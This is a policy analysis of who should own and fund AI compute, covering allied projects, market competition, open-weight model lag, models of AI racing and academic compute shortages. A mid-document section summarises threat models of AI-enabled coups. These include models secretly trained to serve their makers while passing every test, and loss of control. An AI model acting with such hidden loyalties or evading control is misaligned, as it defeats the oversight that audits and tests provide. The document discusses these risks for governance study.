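| Arrangement | Who would own the main clusters | Who would pay | Who would decide |
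|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under regulation | Labs and cloud companies | Investors and customers | Companies, within limits that a regulator sets |
| National project | One government | Its taxpayers and lenders | That government |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | Allied governments, companies and investors | Mainly the US government, after consulting the others |
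| International project | A joint body | Member governments | Members, under rules that nobody has yet agreed |

Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. He considers a national project the most secure, because a single government can impose strict rules, but also the most likely to alarm other countries. Private projects rank last for legitimacy, security and safety, and first only for feasibility, where the allied project ranks last. He leaves out academic and open-source projects because he expects the cost to rule them out.

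Cost is also his main reason for bringing in allies and companies. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ operations, 200 times as large as Grok 4's, could be possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, at least as many as chip companies had sold in total by the end of 2025. His estimate of 5 gigawatts for the power needed looks too low. Epoch AI uses a figure of 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt for OpenAI. At that rate, 20 million would draw more than 22 gigawatts, and the data centres would cost about $850 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Later chips should use less power for the same work, but any one organisation would still find it hard to raise the money.

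So far the labs have kept finding private money, as the size of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments shows. A government would struggle to persuade such a company to merge its best work into a public project unless investors lost confidence or the law required it. Belfield expects companies to want a share of the profits, which would leave some of the commercial pressure in place.

The claim that an allied project would resist misuse depends on the allies having real influence. Belfield argues that a president could not easily launch a secret attack with a system that several governments and companies helped to run, and that a project with a clear lead would have less reason to race. But he also expects that the US government would make the final decisions and that allies could only object or leave. Their threat to leave would be weak. He doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk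 losing American military protection by leaving, and without them a rival project would lack most of the chip supply chain.

Britain and Canada had a similar experience with the Manhattan Project. They contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. In June 2026, a US export order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Mythos while some American companies kept their access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. An allied partnership would need binding rights of access to prevent such exclusions, and Belfield admits that Washington may not want to grant them.

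If the remaining labs did join, outsiders refused access would have no other frontier developer to turn to. Today, a researcher whom Anthropic refuses can ask OpenAI or Google. A single public project could be fairer than any of these companies, with published rules and a right of appeal, but whoever controlled it would have much of what they needed to seize power.

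## The case that competition already limits the labs' power

Some people see no need for a public counterweight to the labs because the labs already compete for customers. A lab that raised its prices or refused to serve someone would lose business to a rival. Anyone unhappy with all the closed labs could download an open model nearly as good. On this view, a government that buys chips or merges labs is spending heavily on a problem the market is already solving.

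### The OECD's economic frontier

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, 47 developers offered language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

Many of those models may attract no customers, so the OECD also tracks an "economic frontier", which it introduced in *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025). It scores each model's quality on common benchmarks and compares the score with the price per token. A model is on the frontier if it has the lowest price for its level of quality. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 50 and costs $2, and C scores 45 and costs $4. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both better and cheaper. If a rival then offers a model that scores 55 for $2, B drops off the frontier.

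The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer keeps its place on it for only a few months. The eight include large technology companies and newer AI firms from the United States and China. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year.

The count of eight overstates how many developers rival the leading labs, because a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model of middling quality. In the example, B's developer counts as much as A's. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

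Prices per token can also fall while customers pay more, because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens per task

After an 80% price cut, a task that needs five times as many tokens costs the same as before, and one that needs ten times as many costs twice as much.

The frontier also leaves out the market for compute. The OECD cites 2023 figures showing that three companies held 74% of the global cloud market and Nvidia held 90% of the GPU market. It expects the risks to competition to grow, and thinks Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos may have given the companies chosen for access an unfair advantage. It recommends that governments make compute, data and skills easier to obtain, so its findings do not support leaving everything to the market.

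### How far open-weight models trail

The most recent measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open-weight model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

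Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the tests used. Epoch AI compared models on each day from January to May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its lower estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good as an older closed one, while its higher estimate requires a better score. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Two other estimates, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, cover only hacking skills.

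| Estimate | Tests | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 or 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

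The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. About half a year is therefore a more realistic estimate of the lag than three months. The labs may also have stronger unreleased models, which these estimates cannot include.

A lag of months can also correspond to a large difference in ability. The average gap Epoch AI found was 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

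### Who uses open-weight models

For many customers, a model that is half a year old is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, contrast the newest Chinese models with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025 but, they say, did no economically valuable work. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

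In a 2026 survey of developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a lab, so they probably exaggerate the popularity of open-weight models.

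Developers also put open models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacle they named most often was the cost of infrastructure or compute.

### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report in November. The chairmen conclude that businesses across the economy already use these models because they are cheap, adaptable and almost as good as the best American ones. They found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report was published.

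IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes their three main examples, which show how differently companies use the models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

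The chairmen consider this a security risk. They say that Chinese developers used fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and that state support lets them charge prices American firms struggle to match. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. They fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

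The comparison with Huawei is weak for most of the uses in the report. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one would take six months. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so those developers could not pressure them by ending a contract. The chairmen have a stronger point about hidden models like the one in Composer 2, because a customer cannot replace a model it does not know about.

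The chairmen make 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These include a list of the models inside each product, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a programme to build American open-weight models. The ban would leave federal contractors with fewer alternatives to the closed labs. The programme shows that the chairmen do not expect competition alone to produce a good American substitute.

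### Rivals that rent from the same companies

Competition between model developers does little to limit the power of the companies that own the chips, because rival developers often rent chips from the same few hyperscalers. Some closed labs rent from their competitors, as Anthropic does from Google and SpaceX.

Owners of older chips also have a cost advantage over newcomers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, compares the cost of running a model on old and new hardware. To produce each token, a chip has to read the active part of the model from memory, so he measures the cost of moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data:

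cost per petabyte = hourly cost of the chip ÷ petabytes it moves per hour

An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs about $0.32 an hour in electricity and operations, and moves about 6 petabytes. A new GB300 moves almost 16 petabytes, but with its purchase price spread over four years it costs about $2.76 an hour:

old H100: $0.32 ÷ 6.0 ≈ $0.054

new GB300: $2.76 ÷ 15.8 ≈ $0.174

The newcomer pays 3.2 times as much as an established owner, who can therefore set a price that makes a profit on old chips and a loss on new ones. Matsuoka expects the difference to shrink to about 1.9 times in 2027, then grow to three or four times by 2030 as today's chips are paid off in turn. These forecasts depend heavily on memory prices. His calculation also assumes that the old chips suit the job, but the largest models run better on new ones with more memory.

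The owners do compete with one another, however, and OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone. Meta is setting up a business to rent out its own spare chips, and SpaceX has leased some to the start-up Reflection AI. More suppliers should help companies that rent compute, although this competition will have little effect on prices while demand exceeds supply.

### If the free models stopped

Nearly all the best open-weight models come from a few companies, any of which could stop releasing them. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through a paid service, although both companies built their reputations on free downloads. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

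Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. If the developer raises the price of its own service, as DeepSeek did in August 2026, other companies can run the same model and charge less. This protects customers against a sudden price rise, but less so as the model ages and falls further behind the closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind them when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If no better open-weight model appeared for a year after its release, the gap would grow to about 14 months.

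A halt to new open-weight releases would also hurt developers who build on other people's models. Matsuoka estimates that a leading training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while matching the previous generation could cost as little as $5 million. But the cheap method starts from a recent open-weight model and improves it with further training. Without new releases, a follower would have to pay for much more of the work. Amazon's decision to release Ergo makes the supply of open-weight models less dependent on China, and a consortium could add to it if companies agreed to share the cost.

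### Whether a lead of a few months matters

A few months' delay matters little to a company that uses AI to answer customers' questions. It could matter much more if AI makes AI research faster, because the leader would then improve more during those months. For skills that double at a steady rate, the difference in ability is:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla applied this to the length of software tasks that models can complete. With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, the leader can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time halved, the ratio would rise to about 3 if the lag stayed the same, but would stay at 1.74 if the lag halved too.

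The outcome therefore depends on whether followers speed up as much as the leaders. Followers could also use AI for their own research, but they have less compute for experiments. A leader can also use its best model internally for months before selling it, and during that time followers couldn't use it or train on its answers. The OECD lists self-improving AI among the features that could give a few developers a lasting lead.

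The public data do not yet show the leading labs pulling away. According to Epoch AI, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. Mozilla's analysis found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. But neither analysis would show a lead in unreleased models, so competition between released models is weak evidence about who will control AI research.

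### Competition policy as an alternative

Governments can also try to make the market more competitive without buying compute. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes an American precedent. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, which invented much of modern electronics, but the company held back products such as the answering machine because they might have hurt its business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists found that later innovation based on those patents rose by 15% outside telecommunications.

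Corrigan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants more competition among compute providers, fairer conditions for smaller developers, and open channels for selling AI products. The precedent he cites suits know-how better than compute, because any number of companies can use a patent at once, but two labs cannot both use the same chip at full speed.

**United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has concentrated on cloud contracts. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" when customers move data elsewhere, and software written for one cloud may not work on another. In 2025 the CMA found that both practices limit customers' choice and that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power, according to its *Actions on cloud and business software*. In March 2026 it accepted non-binding promises from the two companies instead of opening a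 formal cloud case, as Tech Policy Press reported in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. It also investigated Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules. The CMA still thinks the two companies could do more to improve choice in the cloud, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

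The European Union may go further under its Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though neither meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. Gatekeeper status would bring rules on interoperability and limits on locking customers in, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*. Final decisions were due by November.

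ICLE, an American think tank that is often sceptical of antitrust action, objects that the EU's Data Act already covers switching clouds, and that Britain studied the same companies and chose voluntary promises (ICLE, 2026). The first objection is reasonable, since the Commission itself opened a separate inquiry into whether the Digital Markets Act suits cloud services. The British example is less persuasive now that the CMA wants more from both companies.

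In the United States, ordinary antitrust law applies to the labs and cloud companies, but most measures aimed specifically at AI are proposals. Corrigan wrote in May 2025 that the Biden administration had begun exploring how to use competition policy in AI, and urged the Trump administration to continue. The Vanderbilt proposal would require labs to serve similar customers on equal terms. The House chairmen's plan would add American competitors through a national programme and exclude Chinese ones from some markets.

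The British and European cloud cases deal with switching and software rather than the cloud companies' investments in labs, such as Google's in Anthropic. The OECD wants regulators to examine partnerships and acquisitions that could lock in customers or shut out rivals. Regulators could, for example, forbid an investor from requiring a lab to use only the investor's cloud. Banning the investments would be riskier, because Anthropic and OpenAI became serious competitors to Google partly with cloud companies' money.

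Rules on cloud contracts are also less effective during a chip shortage. A start-up that can move its data without paying a fee still needs another cloud company with spare chips, and the labs have already reserved much of the supply for years ahead.

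## Whether spreading compute makes AI safer or more dangerous

The competition that protects customers may also push labs to take risks. If the first lab to build a far more powerful AI wins an enormous prize, every lab has a reason to cut testing short, and a public or pooled project that joined the race could make this worse. But if there are very few developers, whoever controls the best AI might use it to seize power, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with.

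### A race with two teams and with five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described such a race with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses its level of caution *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows it down:

score = *c* − *s*

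The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and only that team's caution then matters. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

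Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its caution by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* on average. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the one case out of *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

(*ε* ÷ *µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε* ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

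If the answer is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a caution of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Other values, worked out from the paper's formulas, give very different results:

| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
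|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Its own capability, or everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Its own capability only | 3% | 1.3% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the last row is an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

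The result depends mostly on the assumption that the first AI permanently determines the outcome. If customers could switch to a later and safer system, a team would gain less from being early. In the model, any team can also make its AI completely safe by slowing down, so a team without rivals would never cause a disaster. A real monopolist might be careless, or might not know how to make its AI safe. The model's definition of disaster also excludes the case where the winner uses a working AI to rule over everyone else.

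### Later models of the race

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that such knowledge can raise or lower the risk when states are racing to build a dangerous weapon. States that discover they are far apart can be more careful, while states that discover they are close have more reason to hurry. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

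Two models from 2026 apply the idea to AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that moves more slowly gives safety research more time to accumulate. Since a disaster at any lab ruins all of them, each lab bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. It will accept another month's delay only if the month lowers the total danger, which the model measures as a cumulative hazard, by at least:

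hurdle = (*N* × *r*) + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. *κ*, at 7.5% a month, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *π* is 0.5:

(3 × 0.25%) + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

If a rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A common rule would cut the risk to 6% by lengthening the period from 18 months to 69. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the risk would still be 57%.

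These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes the labs race at the assumed speed. The model gives a reason to expect more racing with more labs, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the danger is.

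More surprisingly, in Gan's model, if every lab published its research findings at once, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its work. This supports the case for open research, but only under demanding conditions. A single open project, such as Marin, would not end the race, since closed labs could use its findings and keep their own secret. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to published findings. The danger it considers is losing control of an AI, so it does not cover people who use published methods to do harm.

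*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

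But reducing the number of firms does not guarantee caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever AI gets ahead of safety. When that risk rises in proportion to the gap, the firms can end up racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could. Fewer firms might also move faster. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a few large companies with monopoly profits can gather chips and staff more quickly than many small ones, and so reach dangerous models sooner. Gan's model leaves out this effect because every lab in it has the same compute however many rivals there are.

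### Coups with the help of AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that concentration could itself lead to catastrophe. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and enough refusals could stop a coup. AI that can do those people's jobs would remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

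1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. He then no longer needs human support.
2. **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project train its models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots built on such models might pass every test and then turn on the government.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. By breaking into enough of a country's autonomous weapons, they could disable its defences at a critical moment.

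They propose safeguards for both labs and governments. Labs should write rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, build those rules into their models, and let auditors check the models for secret loyalties. They should also share their best systems with several independent groups so that no single group has an advantage. Governments should limit how officials may use AI, supervise the labs, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

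More developers would help most against exclusive access, because rival labs would have similar models and could use them for defence. They would also help against secret loyalties, since more people outside the project would have the expertise to detect them. They would help less against a president who already commands the army, unless the law stopped him from replacing soldiers with AI that obeys only him.

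Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar warned that a small elite could gradually gain control over political and economic decisions. Among other remedies, she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a parliament or court could check what the executive was doing. This would take much less compute than building another frontier lab.

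*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer such an explanation, but it depends on AI that could replace most of a state's staff and soldiers. Today's systems cannot do that, so their argument is a forecast, as is the argument about races.

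### One Western project or several

One of the two dangers is a reason for governments to merge the leading labs, and the other is a reason not to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and concludes that the overall effect of merging is very unclear. Its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

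A merger would end the race among Western companies, but Forethought doubts that this would gain much. Governments could slow that race through regulation, and competition also gives labs reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's models. A merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Combining all Western compute might give the United States a longer lead, and with it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might waste the advantage. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would see a slower project as a benefit.

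It is also unclear whether concentrating compute would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but foreign states would put more effort into attacking it, perhaps before its defences were ready. Spies would also have more ways in if the project employed more people in more buildings than the separate labs would have.

Forethought is more confident about the effect on power. A single project would face no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Competition forces labs to sell good models to survive, so a single project would have less reason to sell its best ones, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also probably work more closely with the White House than several labs would. Its founders could require it to share its models with companies that adapt and sell them, but it might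 ignore the rule once it became powerful enough.

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from loss of control below 10%, so they worry more about who controls the AI. Someone who believes the 75% risk in Gan's scenario would accept a great deal of concentrated power to slow the race. Defenders of concentration also argue that if advanced AI makes terrible weapons easy to build, somebody must be strong enough to stop others from building them. That argument supports a strong regulator at least as well as it supports a single developer.

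Some proposals try to limit both dangers. Forethought suggests requiring a dominant lab to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead. If there are several projects, each could need a central body's approval for any large increase in capability. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership instead of compute. People around the world would hold shares in one or more AGI companies, which would work under stricter corporate governance and a government framework. This could keep the number of racers small while sharing the profits widely. It would do less to prevent a coup, because shareholders rarely know what a company's engineers are doing.

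Governments could also develop AGI together. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) looks at how desirable such a project would be and what form would work best. Forethought describes the papers as work in progress and does not plan to continue most of the research.

### What the evidence shows

None of these models has data to support its central claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, found no direct studies of how AI companies' investment in safety changes with competition. Its case for concern rested on economic theory and studies of other industries. It also noted that companies have a reason to invest in safety, since releasing a dangerous model may lose them their customers' trust.

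In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

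The two researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. An unplanned analysis of 338 players found that they tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. This fits the idea that rivalry reduces caution, but unplanned findings need a second test. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether five would behave worse. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models assume a disaster that harms everyone.

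The labs' own record, the most direct evidence, is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos for about nine weeks despite strong competition, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But having few frontier labs had not produced good security by 2024, when none of them met RAND's third security level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence of how well these work over time.

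A few companies may find it easier to agree on rules than many would. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. On 29 September, the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It also includes neither of the two things that slow the race in Gan's model, a common pace and full publication of findings.

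Testing whether AI is safer with few developers or many would require comparing periods or countries that differ in the number of labs but are otherwise alike. No such cases exist for frontier AI. Models have become much more capable as the number of developers has changed, so either change could explain a rise in accidents.

### Which public compute adds a competitor

In the race models, an extra developer matters only if it could be the first to build the decisive AI. Most of the compute that governments fund is far too small for that. A researcher who uses public chips to test a finished model for dangerous skills, or to study how it works inside, does not join the race. Such work can also protect against coups, because outside experts might find a secret loyalty that a lab's own staff had hidden in a model. But it requires access to the models, which the labs control.

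Safety research could still affect the race indirectly. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if labs didn't change their speed. But labs respond to the lower danger by going faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the gain, and the research is still worth doing. Labs could also learn from test results how close their rivals are, which might make them hurry or relax.

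A public developer at the frontier does add a competitor, and its effect depends on how it behaves. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk, a third team that behaved like the others would raise the risk to 67%. Suppose instead that the third team were a public developer that always chose complete safety, and that the two private teams kept their caution at 1/2. With the same range of capability as its rivals, it would win only about 4% of the time:

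(1 − 0.04) × 50% ≈ 48%

Even if a careful developer always had the maximum capability, it would win a quarter of the time, and the risk would fall to about 38%. A careful developer therefore needs a large advantage in compute or skill to reduce the risk much by winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what they call "cautious public entry". In their model, a government project that puts safety before speed can encourage private firms to be more careful. That depends on the government keeping its promise to put safety first. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to stay cautious once it fell behind. A public developer would also put frontier AI directly in officials' hands, which raises the risk of a coup.

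Public money could also be used to give existing labs more resources. In the same model, this can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but the effect reverses when there are many. A government taking this approach would therefore have to keep the number of labs small, which would add to the concentration that worries Forethought.

Medium-sized clusters raise a separate problem because they can train dangerous specialised models even though they are too small to compete in the AI race. Training a biological model at the 10²³-operation threshold in President Biden's executive order would take about 80,000 H100-hours at 35% utilisation, or a little over three days on a thousand chips. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, this would cost $120,000 to $240,000. A well-funded group could rent the chips from a cloud company, so a public cluster adds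 less danger than its size suggests. It mainly helps people who could not otherwise afford the chips, most of whom want them for ordinary research.

Releasing model weights openly would spread the danger further. The think tank CFG argues that open-weight models help prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Public programmes could therefore decide separately who may use their chips and whether the results may be released. For example, a team might get compute to train a biology model if it agreed to keep the weights on a secure server until independent testers had examined them.

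Programmes could also review projects before granting them computing time, much as universities review experiments with dangerous germs. Fully reviewing every project would cause long delays, so a programme might ask most applicants only for their identity and a short description of the work. It could reserve full safety reviews for large training runs and any project in biology or hacking. Applicants can lie, so the operators would also need records of what the chips were doing and the power to stop a job. The reviewers should not work for the closed labs, which might want to block research that exposed faults in their products. Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency that runs the machines.

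## What researchers outside the labs lack

Outside researchers need chips to check a lab's safety claims or try a new way of training models. They may also need engineers who can run large experiments and access to the lab's models. Public compute provides only the chips, so its value depends on which of these is scarcest, and that varies with the kind of research.

### How much compute academics have

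The best-known figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a project. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their institution's machines three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a free GPU, and 41% could not run one job across several machines.

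The survey was small, and its organisers found respondents by word of mouth and on social media, so it may not represent academics in general. But Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still relied on it in November 2026, and newer data on published research give a similar picture. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware that authors reported in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2025 the median was 1,248 trillion operations per second, exactly the peak speed of four Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020:

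4 × 312 trillion = 1,248 trillion operations per second

The median was about 1.3 H100s. Of the papers that reported how many GPUs they used, only 12% used nine or more. The median had risen almost 14-fold since 2020, but the compute used to train frontier language models grew about 3,000-fold over the same five years, partly because training runs got longer.

Universities differ greatly in how much computing power they have. UT Austin Computer Science advertises more than 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, while one American college in the 2024 survey had only four consumer graphics chips in a desktop computer. Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

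Companies are also adding compute much faster. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, compared the large computers of more than 50 American research institutions with those of national laboratories and companies. Capacity grew about 18% a year at universities, 43% at the laboratories and 78% in industry:

1.78 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.51

Industry's lead over universities therefore grew by half each year, a rate at which it doubles in about 20 months.

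Renting more compute is expensive for a group that needs it all year. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) points out that cloud compute is better suited to short bursts of work.

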